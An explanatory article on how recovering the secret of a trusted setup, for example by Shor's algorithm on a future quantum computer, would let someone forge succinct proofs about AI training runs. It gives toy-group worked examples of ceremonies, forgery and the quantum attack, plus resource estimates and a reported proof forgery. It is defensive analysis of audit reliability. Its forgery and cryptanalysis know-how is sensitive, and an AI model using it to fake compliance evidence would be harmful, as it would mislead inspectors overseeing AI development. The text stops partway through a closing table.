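# Forging proofs about AI training after a quantum computer recovers the secret of a trusted setup

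## Succinct proofs and the assumption they rest on

A succinct proof is a short piece of data that lets one party check the result of another party's long computation without redoing it. Computer scientists worked out the theory in the 1980s and 1990s. Thaler (2022) writes in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* that naive implementations would take trillions of years to produce a proof, even for short programs, and that practical systems emerged in roughly the preceding decade. Many of these systems check each proof against public parameters computed from a secret number, which the people who generated the parameters then had to delete. A large quantum computer could recover the number from the parameters alone, and anyone who had the number could use an ordinary computer to produce accepted proofs of false statements.

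As a running example, suppose a developer tells an inspector that the model with fingerprint W was trained on the dataset with fingerprint D, by a stated procedure P, using at most C arithmetic operations. The developer treats the weights and the data as trade secrets and will show neither. The inspector could check the claim by replaying the training, but only if the developer handed over everything and gave up the secrecy. An outside auditor could check it instead, but only if both sides trusted the same one. A succinct proof is a third option. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) built a system that publishes such proofs, described in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*. The example here follows their setting and adds the compute limit.

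### The parts of a training claim

The *statement* is the public part: W, D, P and C. The *witness* is what the developer must know for the statement to hold: the data, the weights and every intermediate value of the training run. The *circuit* is the fixed set of equations that encodes the computation. If its designers wrote it correctly, values that satisfy all the equations exist only when training on the data really produces the weights.

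A circuit can express addition and multiplication directly, but other operations have to be encoded indirectly. To encode "c is the larger of a and b", Waiwitlikhit and colleagues use the equation (c − a)(c − b) = 0, which forces c to equal one of the two, and add range checks that c − a and c − b are not negative. To encode division of a by c with remainder r, they write a = b·c + r and require r to lie between 0 and c − 1. Checking the compute limit takes almost no extra work, because a circuit for a given architecture and number of training steps has a fixed size, so the inspector can count its operations.

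The developer runs the *prover*, a program that takes the statement and the witness and outputs a proof. The inspector runs the *verifier*, which takes the statement and the proof and outputs accept or reject. Proving takes much longer than verifying. For one training step of an image classifier on one image, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues measured between 47 and 328 seconds of proving, depending on numerical precision, and about 10 milliseconds of verifying.

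The fingerprints are *commitments*, short values that each fix some data. An *opening* is later evidence that the data has a claimed value. D could be a hash of the dataset and some random padding, which would prevent outsiders from confirming a guess about the dataset's contents. To open D in full, the developer would reveal the dataset and the padding, and the inspector would hash them again. A commitment is *binding* if nobody can open it to two different values. If D were not binding, the developer could train on pirated books, publish D, and later open it to a dataset with no pirated books.

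The proof itself contains a second layer of commitments, and the secret number matters in this layer. The prover commits to long lists of intermediate values, then opens those commitments only at the few places where the verifier needs a value. The verifier can therefore accept a forged proof about D and W even when both are ordinary hashes that remain binding.

*Soundness* means that a feasible prover cannot get a false statement accepted. Fingerprints are so much shorter than datasets that, whatever the developer actually did, some dataset almost certainly exists that has fingerprint D and trains into a model with fingerprint W. Nobody could find that dataset, so a proof that it merely exists would be worthless to the inspector. The inspector needs a stronger property called knowledge soundness. Zcash's *Proof systems*, a chapter in the documentation of the Halo 2 software, defines it as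 the property that an accepted proof shows the prover knew a witness. Cryptographers make "knew" precise by requiring an extractor, a procedure that can compute the witness if it may observe exactly how the prover generates the proof. A training claim is therefore false if the developer has no training run to show that matches D and W.

A proof is *zero-knowledge* if it reveals nothing about the witness except that the prover had one. A system can lose soundness and still be zero-knowledge, in which case forged proofs reveal nothing more than honest ones.

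### Proofs and arguments

In everyday use "proof" covers two different guarantees, and the whole subject turns on the difference.

Soundness in the strict sense holds against every prover, including one with unlimited time and any machine that physics allows. In Thaler's definition, for every false claim and every prover strategy, the probability over the verifier's random choices that the verifier accepts is at most some small number, called the soundness error. The textbook limit of 1/3 is a convention, since repeating the protocol shrinks the error. Systems in use aim for an error below 2^−128.

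An *argument* system is defined like a proof system, except that soundness has to hold only against provers that run in polynomial time, meaning their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. False statements may have "proofs" that the verifier would accept, as long as finding one would take an infeasible amount of computing.

Short commitments push a system into the second class. There are 2^8,000,000,000 possible files of one gigabyte and only 2^256 fingerprints of 256 bits, so an astronomical number of files share each fingerprint. Openings to the wrong file exist, and binding consists in nobody's being able to find one. The practical systems known as SNARKs carry the admission in their name, which stands for succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge. (Thaler reserves "proof" for the strict sense in most of his book, then gives in and calls the data that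 a SNARK prover outputs a proof, as everyone does.)

So the inspector's confidence rests on a belief about what the developer, or anyone helping the developer, can compute. That belief can become outdated as machines and algorithms improve. In their introduction, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues call their system's guarantees "unconditional", which is accurate in the sense that the inspector need not trust the developer or a third party. The guarantees are not strictly unconditional, though, because knowledge soundness, as the paper correctly defines it a few paragraphs later, is a guarantee only against a computationally bounded prover. A quantum computer would not weaken the soundness of a strict proof system, but its effect on an argument depends on which problem must be hard for the argument to be sound.

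### Hiding numbers in a group

For these systems, the hard problem concerns elliptic curves. An elliptic curve here is the set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation y² = x³ + ax + b, where the coordinates are whole numbers modulo a large prime, together with one extra point that serves as zero. Adding any two points by a geometric rule gives a third. As with ordinary addition, the order does not matter and every point has a negative.

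For a point G, called the generator, aG means the sum of a copies of G. Computing aG from a is fast even when a is enormous, because repeated doubling (2G, 4G, 8G and so on) reduces the work to a few hundred additions. Finding a from G and aG is the *discrete logarithm* problem. On most curves in practical use, the fastest classical methods that Thaler reports take a number of steps near the square root of the group's size, which is more than 2^127 steps for a typical group of about 2^255 elements. Nobody has proved that a faster classical method is impossible. Thaler also notes that a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm solves the problem in polynomial time.

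The worked examples use a group of 17 elements, small enough to write out. Its generator is G, so the elements are 0, G, 2G, ..., 16G, and 17G = 0. The notation [a] means aG. Arithmetic on the numbers in brackets is modulo 17, so only the remainder after division by 17 counts. For example, [9] + [12] = [4], because 21 leaves a remainder of 4. Division also works because 17 is prime. One third is 6, because 3 × 6 = 18, which leaves a remainder of 1.

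The notation [9] shows the number 9, but the corresponding point on a real curve is written as two long coordinates with no visible connection to 9. In the toy group, anyone can find the number by adding G to itself at most 16 times and comparing each result with the point.

Anyone can add [a] and [b] to get [a + b] without knowing a or b, and can multiply [a] by a known number k to get [ka]. But nobody knows an efficient classical way to compute [ab] from [a] and [b] alone. A *pairing* makes it possible to check a product without computing [ab]. It is a map e that takes two points and returns an element of a third group, and the result depends only on the product of the two hidden numbers. A verifier who has [a], [b] and [c] can therefore check whether c = ab by comparing e([a], [b]) with e([c], [1]). In the toy group, e([3], [7]) equals e([4], [1]), because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves remainder 4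 when divided by 17, and it differs from e([5], [1]).

The output of the pairing lies in a different group, and nobody can feed it back in, so a verifier gets one multiplication and no more. One is enough to build a commitment scheme for polynomials. (Most practical pairings take their two inputs from two different curve groups of the same size. Using one group for both, as Thaler also does, changes nothing in the arithmetic.)

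### From equations to one random question

A training circuit has far too many equations for the inspector to check one by one. Polynomials let the verifier check them all at once. Suppose a circuit contains just two multiplications and the prover's values are 2 × 4 = 8 and 3 × 5 = 15. Number the rows 1 and 2 and run a polynomial through each column:

- A(X) = X + 1 gives the first factors, 2 and 3.
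- B(X) = X + 3 gives the second factors, 4 and 5.
- C(X) = 7X + 1 gives the products, 8 and 15.

Both multiplications are correct exactly when A(X)·B(X) − C(X) is zero at X = 1 and X = 2, or equivalently, when (X − 1)(X − 2) divides it. Here the difference is X² − 3X + 2 = (X − 1)(X − 2), so the quotient H is 1. A million multiplications would still reduce to a single identity, A·B − C = H·Z, where Z is the polynomial that is zero at every row.

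The verifier tests the identity at one random point r. Two different polynomials of degree at most d can agree at no more than d points (the Schwartz-Zippel lemma), so a false identity passes the test with probability at most d/17 in the toy example, where r has 17 possible values. With a real group and a degree of about a million, the bound is about 2^−235.

Suppose the prover cheats and claims that 3 × 5 = 14. The third polynomial becomes C(X) = 6X + 2 and the difference becomes (X − 1)², which is not divisible by (X − 1)(X − 2). Whatever constant the prover commits to as H, the test passes at no more than two of the 17 points. But a prover who knows in advance that r will be 5 can calculate that the left side will be (5 − 1)² = 16 and pick H = 7, because 7 × 4 × 3 = 84, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 17. The verifier then accepts the wrong multiplication. The test therefore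 works only if the prover commits before learning r.

In an interactive protocol, the inspector enforces the order by sending r only after the commitments arrive. The *Fiat-Shamir* transformation does this without an inspector. The prover computes r as a hash of the statement and all the commitments so far, and the verifier recomputes the hash. Changing a commitment changes r, so a cheating prover can only keep trying until it gets an r that lets the false proof pass. This takes eight or nine tries on average in the toy group and is infeasible in a real one. The hash must include the statement. Thaler notes that some implementations left it out, and attacks followed.

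Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) used a closely related device in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*. The group, most of them at Google Quantum AI, wanted to show that they had an efficient circuit for attacking elliptic curves without publishing it. They tested the secret circuit on nine thousand inputs that a hash function generated from the circuit itself, which kept them from choosing a circuit to suit the inputs.

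The security analysis of Fiat-Shamir assumes that the hash is a perfectly random function, which no real hash is. This is a second assumption, in addition to the hardness of the discrete logarithm problem. Shor's algorithm threatens the discrete logarithm assumption. The transformation also makes a proof, whether genuine or forged, a plain file that the developer can post once and anyone can check for years afterwards.

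### The argument in numbered premises

In systems with a trusted setup, the polynomials must also match at a secret number τ, which is the same for every proof. The public parameters are the elements [1], [τ], [τ²] and so on, called the "powers of tau", and the prover can compute commitments from them without knowing τ. The secret τ is a *trapdoor*, because a prover who knows it is in the same position as the cheat who knew that r would be 5, but permanently and for every statement.

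1. The parameters determine the trapdoor. Exactly one number τ fits a given [τ], among 17 candidates in the toy group and about 2^255 in a real one. Deleting every copy of τ leaves that unchanged, and only the difficulty of the discrete logarithm keeps the number out of reach.

2. A quantum computer can compute it. Of the five steps, this one alone waits on hardware that nobody has built. Babbush and colleagues estimate that fewer than half a million physical qubits would suffice for the 256-bit curve that Bitcoin uses.

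3. Whoever holds the trapdoor can open commitments falsely. Thaler calls τ "toxic waste" for this reason: it destroys binding.

4. False openings give accepted proofs of any statement. This does not follow from the third premise by itself. The forger has to satisfy all of the verifier's checks together, at challenge points that come from hashing the forged commitments.

5. Training proofs that use such parameters therefore stop being evidence. Once somebody may hold τ, an accepted file could come from a developer who trained the model as claimed or from a forger who trained nothing, and the inspector's verifier accepts both. One quantum computation is enough for any number of forgeries, since every later step runs on an ordinary computer. Babbush and colleagues call this an on-setup attack.

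## The secret behind the parameters and what a ceremony guarantees

A trusted setup produces a list of group elements called a *structured reference string*, or SRS. For a secret number τ, which must not be zero, and a chosen length n, the powers-of-tau SRS is the list

[1], [τ], [τ²], ..., [τⁿ].

*Lite-PoT* (Ng, Moreno-Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) defines the SRS as two lists built from the same τ, one for each of the pairing's two curve groups. The toy group needs only one list. With τ = 6 and n = 3, the powers are 1, 6, 36 and 216, which leave remainders of 1, 6, 2 and 12 when divided by 17. The SRS is therefore [1], [6], [2], [12].

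### What the structure is for

The powers let anyone evaluate a polynomial at τ in hidden form without knowing τ. For example, to evaluate X² − 3X + 2, which was A·B − C in the circuit with two multiplications, the prover takes [τ²], subtracts three copies of [τ] and adds two copies of [1]. In the toy group this gives [2] − 3[6] + 2[1] = [−14] = [3]. Someone who knew τ could confirm the result by computing (6 − 1)(6 − 2) = 20, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 17. On a real curve, the prover does the same additions on points with long coordinates and ends with a point whose number she cannot work out.

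That point is her commitment to the polynomial, and it is a single group element even if the polynomial has a million coefficients. Nobody knows an efficient classical way to make [τ⁴] from [1], [τ], [τ²] and [τ³], so a string that stops at [τⁿ] only supports polynomials up to degree n and circuits up to a corresponding size.

A *uniform* reference string, by contrast, is a list of random elements with no planned relation between them, such as [3], [14], [9], [7]. Anyone can make one by hashing public text to points on the curve, and nobody learns the hidden numbers. Bulletproofs and Halo 2 use parameters of this kind. Hashing cannot make a powers-of-tau string, because once the second element is [τ], the third has to be [τ²], and a hash would produce that element with a probability of about one in 2^255. Someone has to calculate the powers from τ, or from pieces of τ, and could keep the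 secret they used.

### One string for many circuits

The powers of tau do not depend on any particular circuit. A setup is *universal* if one string works for every circuit up to a given size, and *circuit-specific* if each circuit needs its own string.

Groth16, a widely used proof system that Jens Groth published in 2016, needs both kinds. Pruden and Matlala (2021) describe its setup as two phases: one that produces generic powers of tau, and another that converts them into parameters for a single circuit. Bottinelli (2020), in *Security Considerations of zk-SNARK Parameter Multi-Party Computation*, gives a simplified version in which a polynomial P encodes the circuit. If P(X) = 3X + 1, anyone can calculate [P(τ)] from the string, which in the toy group is 3[6] + [1] = [2]. The participants in phase 2 then multiply this element by a further secret α. With α = 5, they publish [10]. A different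 circuit has a different P, so its designers must repeat phase 2, but they can reuse phase 1. (The zero-knowledge proof that Babbush and colleagues published about their own secret attack circuit uses Groth16.)

For training claims, a developer who used Groth16 would need a new phase 2 whenever the architecture or the number of training steps changed. A universal string would cover every run that fits within its length, but a single leak of τ would affect every circuit that relies on the string. The extra secret in Groth16, α, does not protect against a quantum computer, because it is the discrete logarithm of [10] with respect to [2], and both elements are public.

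### Making the string in turns

In the simplest setup, one trusted party chooses τ, publishes the string and deletes τ. It is hard to find a party that everyone accepts, and Bottinelli notes that the ability to counterfeit a lot of money may be enough to make that party dishonest. A ceremony splits the job among many people.

It works because anyone can change the secret inside a string without knowing it. Given a string for τ, a participant picks a random nonzero share s and multiplies [τ] by s, [τ²] by s², [τ³] by s³ and so on. The result is a valid string for sτ. Suppose three participants with shares 2, 5 and 4 take turns, starting from the string for τ = 1:

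| Participant | Share | Multipliers (modulo 17) | String afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | none | none | [1], [1], [1], [1] |
| Alice | 2 | 2, 4, 8 | [1], [2], [4], [8] |
| Bob | 5 | 5, 8, 6 | [1], [10], [15], [14] |
| Carol | 4 | 4, 16, 13 | [1], [6], [2], [12] |

The final secret is τ = 2 × 5 × 4 = 40, which leaves a remainder of 6. On a real curve, none of the three participants ever sees τ. Each then deletes their own share.

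Carol goes last and could cheat in several ways, so the others check her update before they accept it. For example, she might discard the string from Alice and Bob and publish a new one made from a secret she knows. To rule this out, she must prove that she multiplied the old string by a share of her own. In *Implementing the powers of tau contributor*, arnaucube programs a version in which the contributor publishes the share in hidden form, here [4]. Anyone can then compare e([10], [4]) with e([6], [1]), which agree because 10 × 4 = 40 = 6 modulo 17. If Carol had swapped in her own secret, she would have to publish, in hidden form, the ratio of her secret to the one behind Bob's string, which she has no feasible way to compute.

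She might also publish elements that are not consecutive powers, such as [1], [6], [3], [12]. The pairing exposes this because e([6], [6]) does not equal e([3], [1]). Ng and colleagues give a single equation, with random weights, that tests every element of a long string at once. Finally, Carol might choose 0 as her share. The verifier rejects this share because it would turn every element after [1] into zero and leave a trapdoor that everybody knows.

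Many ceremonies add a last share from a *random beacon*, a public value that nobody could know before a set time. *Scalable Multi-party Computation for zk-SNARK Parameters in the Random Beacon Model* (Bowe, Gabizon and Miers, 2017) introduced this step. Zcash, a cryptocurrency with private transactions, derived its beacon from the hash of a Bitcoin block that it had picked before the block was mined. The beacon's share adds no secrecy because everyone knows it, but it stops the last participant from steering the result.

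No check can show that participants deleted their secrets, and even an honest participant may fail to do so. Bottinelli points out that a program's variables stay in memory after the function that used them has finished, and that compilers sometimes remove the instruction to erase them because nothing later in the program reads that memory.

### Ceremonies since 2016

Zcash ran the first ceremony for a major system in October 2016. Vitalik Buterin's *How do trusted setups work?* (2022) says it could have only six participants because the protocol needed many rounds of communication. *The Design of the Ceremony*, by the organiser, Electric Coin Company, describes how the six protected their shares. Each bought a new computer, removed the wifi and bluetooth radios before switching it on, and never connected it to a network. Messages travelled on write-once DVDs, which left a permanent record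 of everything that had gone into the machine. The company conceded that the six could have colluded and filmed the whole thing "as a stage-magic trick", so outsiders had no proof that any of these precautions were taken.

One of the six was Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer whom the organiser invited because he had been sceptical. Todd worried less about participants colluding than about the many ways somebody could compromise them against their will. He later took down his account of the ceremony until some questions about it were answered.

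The protocol of Bowe and colleagues removed the need to name all participants in advance, so people could join, contribute once and leave. Zcash used it for a ceremony called Powers of Tau, which ran from November 2017 to April 2018. *Conclusion of the Powers of Tau Ceremony* (ebfull and jasondavies, 2018) reports 87 contributions and a string long enough for circuits with 2^21 (about two million) multiplications. Two contributors flew in a plane with radioactive material to seed their random number generator. Electric Coin Company's *Completion of the Sapling MPC* records over 90 contributions to a phase 2 for Sapling, a Zcash upgrade, between May and August 2018.

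The Perpetual Powers of Tau ceremony has accepted contributions since 2019. Its entry on Ethereum's website, *Perpetual Powers of Tau*, lists more than 530 million powers, enough for circuits with 2^28 (about 268 million) constraints.

Ethereum's own KZG ceremony, which ran for 208 days from 13 January to 8 August 2023, drew many more contributions. Ethereum Foundation (2024) counted 141,416 but warned that this is not the number of people who took part, because many contributions came from linked addresses under one owner. The ceremony produced short strings. Ng and colleagues report that Ethereum's application needs between 2^12 and 2^15 powers, so the ceremony with the most contributions of the four did not produce enough powers for a training circuit with millions of multiplications.

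In each of these ceremonies, a coordinator passed the string from one contributor to the next and could have turned people away. *Powers-of-Tau to the People* (Nikolaenko, Ragsdale and colleagues, 2022) replaced the coordinator with a program on the Ethereum blockchain that accepts any valid contribution from anyone who pays the fee. For a string of only 2^10 elements, the fee was about $315 per contribution, which is why Ng and colleagues looked for a cheaper method.

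### What one deleted share guarantees

A ceremony guarantees that nobody can learn τ if at least one participant chose a share at random and deleted every copy of it, and if discrete logarithms in the group are infeasible to compute. The usual summary, that a ceremony is secure if one participant was honest, omits the second condition.

Suppose Alice and Carol pool their shares from the toy ceremony, while Bob has deleted his. They know that τ = 2 × 4 × s = 8s for some unknown s. As s runs from 1 to 16, 8s takes each value from 1 to 16 exactly once, so their shares alone do not exclude any candidate for τ. The published string excludes every candidate except τ = 6, because only that value gives [6] as the second element. Because Bob deleted his share, Alice and Carol face the same discrete logarithm problem as anyone else who downloads the string, but his deletion does not make that problem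 harder.

(Strictly, the guarantee needs somewhat more than hard discrete logarithms, because the published powers might help an attacker in some cleverer way. Ng and colleagues rely on the *strong Diffie-Hellman assumption*, which holds that nobody given the string can feasibly produce a number c together with the element [1/(τ + c)]. Anyone who can compute discrete logarithms can do this easily, by finding τ and dividing.)

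Published descriptions differ in how many of these conditions they state. ebfull and jasondavies begin their claim with "Assuming the cryptography is sound". In its announcement of the KZG ceremony, Ethereum Foundation (2023) mentioned only that a single participant must conceal the secret. Electric Coin Company made a stronger claim about the 2016 ceremony, writing that after one deletion "the toxic waste could never be created". The six participants could indeed no longer create it by recombining their shares, but someone who solves the discrete logarithm could still compute it. The technical papers state the conditions more carefully. For instance, Ng and colleagues allow their attacker to corrupt every contributor except one, but assume that the attacker's computing power is bounded.

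The guarantee also requires that somebody checked the string. Verifying one update to a string for 2^21 multiplications could take 55 minutes with the original method, and the protocol's designers did not expect ordinary users to do it. *Trust, But Verify When Using the Powers of Tau* (Baghery, 2025) describes simple attacks that are possible unless either every end user or every participant in the ceremony verifies the final string. People can do this with existing software, though it is inconvenient, and Baghery proposes a much faster check.

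If the guarantee fails, the verifier is the one harmed. ebfull and jasondavies note that proofs made with the Zcash parameters would remain zero-knowledge even if every participant had been compromised. The inspector therefore has far more reason than the developer to care how the ceremony went.

### Why deletion stops mattering

Now suppose that someone can compute discrete logarithms. They can then recover the product of the shares from the final string, and a forger needs only that product. In the toy group, the product is 6, and 256 different triples of nonzero shares multiply to it. Deleting the shares can hide which triple the participants used, but this doesn't prevent forgery.

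Extra participants do not help against a quantum computer. They increase the number of share combinations that could have produced the published string, but all those combinations have the same product, which is the secret. Recovering the secret from a string with 141,416 contributions is therefore the same problem as recovering it from a string of the same kind made by one person. Babbush and colleagues note that a quantum computer could recover the secret from the published elements of both Ethereum's string and the Sapling parameters, regardless of what the participants had erased.

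A forger who knows that τ = 6 and knows Alice's and Carol's shares can also recover the share Bob deleted. Dividing 6 by 8, the product of their shares, gives 5 modulo 17. Bob properly destroyed every record of his share, but the strings from before and after his turn still determined it.

The same reasoning applies to ceremonies that never close. *Perpetual Powers of Tau*, a report by the project's organisers at Privacy & Scaling Explorations, argues that continuous contributions improve security over time. More contributions raise the chance that somebody deleted a share, but they do not make the discrete logarithm harder to compute or affect a verifier who adopted an earlier version of the string.

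### What the ceremony is worth in the meantime

Ceremonies still matter because they defend against insiders. A single organiser who secretly saved τ could have forged proofs from the first day, with no new hardware. The quantum attack still needs a far larger machine. Willow, Google's leading processor, has 105 physical qubits according to Physics World, while Babbush and colleagues estimate that the attack would take half a million. The gap can't be converted into a number of years, because the same researchers warn against expecting steady, predictable progress.

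Protection against insiders grows quickly with the first few participants. If each of six participants independently had a one-in-ten chance of being dishonest or compromised, the chance that all six were would be one in a million. More participants would soon make the risk negligible, but only if their failures were independent. A flaw in software that everyone used, such as a predictable random number generator, would expose all the shares together, however many people contributed. Ethereum's organisers therefore set aside part of their ceremony for 14 special contributions, which drew their randomness from sources such as a chemical explosion, a marble machine and a satellite. An inspector judging the risk from insiders can learn more from a few contributions like these than from the total of 141,416.

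The inspector can get a stronger guarantee by taking part. If she contributes a share, deletes it and confirms that the final string includes her contribution, she no longer has to trust any other participant. The Sapling ceremony supported this by letting each contributor run a verifier and look for the hash that their own software had produced. Taking part protects her against insiders about as well as a trusted setup can, but it adds no protection against someone whose quantum computer can recover the secret.

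The value of the protection therefore depends on how long she must keep accepting new proofs. For an audit that ends this year, insiders are the more pressing threat, and a well-run ceremony removes most of it. If two governments wrote the same parameters into an agreement meant to last twenty years, the ceremony would protect them only until someone had a quantum computer that could recover the secret, and they could not know in advance when that would happen.

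## Computing the secret with Shor's algorithm

In 1994 Peter Shor devised an algorithm that computes discrete logarithms on a quantum computer. To find τ, an attacker needs only two elements of the published string, G and Q = τG. In the toy string these are [1] and [6]. The attacker sees both only as points and has to compute τ, which is 6.

A quantum computer stores numbers in registers made of *qubits*. A register can be in a *superposition* of many numbers. Each number has an *amplitude*, which behaves like an arrow with a length and a direction. Measuring the register gives one of the numbers at random, with probability equal to the square of its arrow's length, and destroys the rest.

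A quantum computer can apply a function to every input in a superposition, but a measurement then gives only one random input and its output, which a laptop could have calculated. The common description of a quantum computer as a machine that tries every answer at once is therefore misleading. A useful algorithm has to make the amplitudes of unhelpful results cancel before it measures.

### The algorithm in the toy group

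The quantum computer first puts two registers, a and b, into an equal superposition of all 17 × 17 = 289 pairs of numbers from 0 to 16.

Next it computes the point aG + bQ in another register. This takes only additions of known points, so the machine does not need τ. In bracket notation the result is [a + 6b]. There are 17 possible results, and each comes from exactly 17 pairs. Suppose the machine measures this register and finds [3]. The superposition now contains only the pairs that lead to [3]:

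(3, 0), (14, 1), (8, 2), (2, 3), (13, 4), ...

Each time b rises by 1, a falls by 6 modulo 17, so any two of these pairs would be enough to compute τ. For example, the first two give τ = (3 − 14)/(1 − 0) = −11, which is 6 modulo 17. But a measurement gives only one pair. If the attacker started again to get another, the point register would almost certainly give a different result on a real curve, and this formula would not work on the two pairs.

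The machine therefore doesn't measure a and b yet. It applies the *quantum Fourier transform*, which turns the superposition of pairs (a, b) into a superposition of new pairs (c, d). Every old pair contributes an arrow to every new pair, and that arrow points (ca + db)/17 of the way round a circle. For the new pair (5, 13), the first three old pairs give

- 5 × 3 + 13 × 0 = 15
- 5 × 14 + 13 × 1 = 83
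- 5 × 8 + 13 × 2 = 66

All three leave a remainder of 15 when divided by 17, and so do the other 14, so the 17 arrows point the same way and add up. For the new pair (5, 12), the remainders are 15, 14, 13 and so on through all 17 possible values, so the arrows point in 17 different directions and cancel.

In general, moving one place along the list changes ca + db by d − 6c. The arrows line up only when that change is zero, so the only new pairs left are those with d = τc. (If the point register had shown something other than [3], all the arrows would have turned by a common angle, which affects no probability.)

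Finally, the machine measures c and d. It gets one of 17 equally likely pairs, such as (1, 6), (2, 12) or (5, 13). The attacker can calculate 13/5 = 6 from (5, 13), because 5 × 6 = 30 leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 17. The same division works for every pair except (0, 0).

On a real curve, the registers hold binary numbers whose range does not match the size of the group, so the arrows line up only approximately and an ordinary computer has to correct for the rounding. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) proves, in a language that a computer can check line by line, that the algorithm still finds the logarithm on a standard 256-bit curve with a probability of at least 2/3.

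### Checking the answer

The attacker can check a candidate for τ on a laptop by multiplying G by it and comparing the result with the published element, so the quantum computer only has to succeed occasionally. In the toy group, 6[1] = [6], which matches. If an error in the quantum computer had produced (5, 12) instead, the attacker would have calculated 12/5 = 16, seen that [16] is not [6], and tried again.

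One logarithm is enough for a string of any length, because the other elements contain no other secret. Multiplying [6] by 6 gives [2], and multiplying [2] by 6 gives [12], which completes the toy string. The quantum computation is the same for the 530 million powers of the Perpetual Powers of Tau as for a string that stops at [τ].

A long string does help a classical attacker. Jung Hee Cheon showed in 2006 how to use the higher powers of τ. The toy string includes [τ²] = [2]. Only eight of the 16 nonzero numbers modulo 17 are squares, so an attacker who looks for τ² has half as many candidates. Once she finds that τ² = 2, she only has to try its two roots, 6 and 11. In a large group, a suitable power τ^d reduces the work by a factor of about the square root of d. For the Perpetual Powers of Tau, which uses the curve BN254, the attack would take about 2^113 steps instead of 2^127.

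BN254 has a worse classical weakness that does not depend on the string. Its pairing lets an attacker move the problem into the pairing's output group, where faster methods exist. For this reason, IETF's *Pairing-Friendly Curves* (2025), a draft from the body that standardises internet protocols, puts the curve's security at no more than 100 bits, or about 2^100 steps. A machine doing a billion billion steps per second would need about 40,000 years to complete that many. A classical attacker therefore could not feasibly recover τ using either weakness, and a quantum attacker does not need them.

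The attacker can also choose which group to work in, because a real setup publishes powers of τ in both of the pairing's input groups. The easier target is τG in the first group, where each coordinate is one number modulo the curve's prime. On BN254, and on the BLS12-381 curve that Ethereum's ceremony used, each coordinate in the second group is a pair of such numbers, so a point there takes twice as many qubits to store, and multiplying two coordinates takes at least three multiplications modulo the prime.

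An attacker with only a verification key would have to run Shor's algorithm in the second group, because a KZG verification key encodes τ only in that group. But provers need encodings of the powers of τ in the first group to make their commitments, so those encodings are public wherever anyone is allowed to produce proofs.

### What one run costs

Physical qubits make errors far too often for a long computation; Google's estimate assumes one error in a thousand operations. An error-corrected machine therefore spreads each *logical qubit* over many physical ones and repeatedly corrects their errors. Its running time depends mainly on the number of *Toffoli gates*, operations that flip one qubit if two others are both 1, because these take much longer than most other gates.

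Nearly all the Toffoli gates go into computing aG + bQ. A quantum computer that handled one bit of a or b at a time would need hundreds of point additions. To reduce that number, an ordinary computer prepares tables of points, and the quantum computer looks up the right point for 16 bits at once. *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days* (Häner, Tripier and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for trapped-ion machines that needs 28 additions of about 1.4 million Toffoli gates each. The registers a and b have 466 bits in total, but the machine never holds them all at once, because it can measure the qubits for one addition before it prepares those for the next.

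Babbush and colleagues published two estimates in March 2026 for secp256k1, the curve that Bitcoin uses. One design needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other needs at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. Either would fit on a superconducting machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates. To get running times, they assume that each gate takes 15 microseconds, 10 for the control electronics to react plus another 5. The computation then takes 18 minutes with 70 million gates and 23 minutes with 90 million.

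### A proof of the estimate, and a forgery

To support the estimate without publishing their circuit for point addition, the researchers wrote a program that takes a circuit as secret input, simulates it on test inputs, checks the answers and counts its qubits and gates. They ran this program in SP1, a tool for proving that a program produced a given output, and used Groth16 to turn the resulting proof into a short zero-knowledge proof.

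Two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits forged a proof of a better result. According to its *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, the proof passed Google's original verifier under the same verification key. The forged result was a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, which no quantum circuit for point addition could achieve.

The forger exploited two bugs in the program that checked the circuit. The program accepted operation codes outside the permitted range, and for some of them it carried out a Toffoli gate without counting it. It also failed to check that a gate's output qubit was different from its two inputs. If all three are the same qubit, the simulated gate resets it to 0. A real quantum gate cannot do this, because a reset erases information needed to run the gate backwards. Because the forger could reset qubits freely, they could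 build the circuit almost like an ordinary digital one.

The flaw was in the program, not in SP1 or Groth16. Both correctly established that the program had accepted some input, but acceptance did not guarantee everything it was meant to. Training proofs have the same weakness, since a developer could exploit a mistake in the training circuit without a quantum computer. Google corrected the program, and Babbush and colleagues record the fix in a note on the second version of their paper. Trail of Bits agree that the scientific claims are unaffected.

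The estimate no longer depends on that proof, because Schrottenloher published a complete circuit in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (June 2026). This circuit needs about 1.5% more qubits than Google's secret circuit and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates.

### Cheaper circuits since March

Google had also released its software for checking circuits, and the company Eigen Labs used it to start an open competition, ECDSA.Fail. More than a hundred people, many of them working with AI agents, submitted circuits for adding two points on secp256k1. The score was the number of logical qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) report in *ECDSA.Fail* that the best score fell by 86% in about two months. The best circuit by then used 1,151 logical qubits and about 1.3 million Toffoli gates, giving it a score less than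 half of Google's.

That comparison makes the competition's circuits look somewhat better than they would be in Shor's algorithm, because the competition's rules supply one of the two points as ordinary data, whereas in Shor's algorithm the point comes from a table lookup in superposition. When Long and colleagues adapted the circuit to accept such a point, it needed 1,162 qubits and 1.68 million Toffoli gates, still fewer of both than Google's, and gave the right answer on 99.8% of random inputs. Circuits improved further after the paper's cutoff. Ivezic (2026), in *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound*, describes an 893-qubit circuit that stays within Google's Toffoli gate limit.

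All these figures are for a single point addition. The researchers told The Block that their circuits do not fully implement Shor's algorithm and leave out physical error correction. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) calculates the resources needed for a full run with the circuit that led the competition on 12 November. The table compares this result with earlier designs for 256-bit curves, starting with the one that Roetteler, Naehrig and colleagues (2017) tested gate by gate in simulation in *Quantum Resource Estimates for Computing Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*.

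| Design | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates per run |
|---|---|---|
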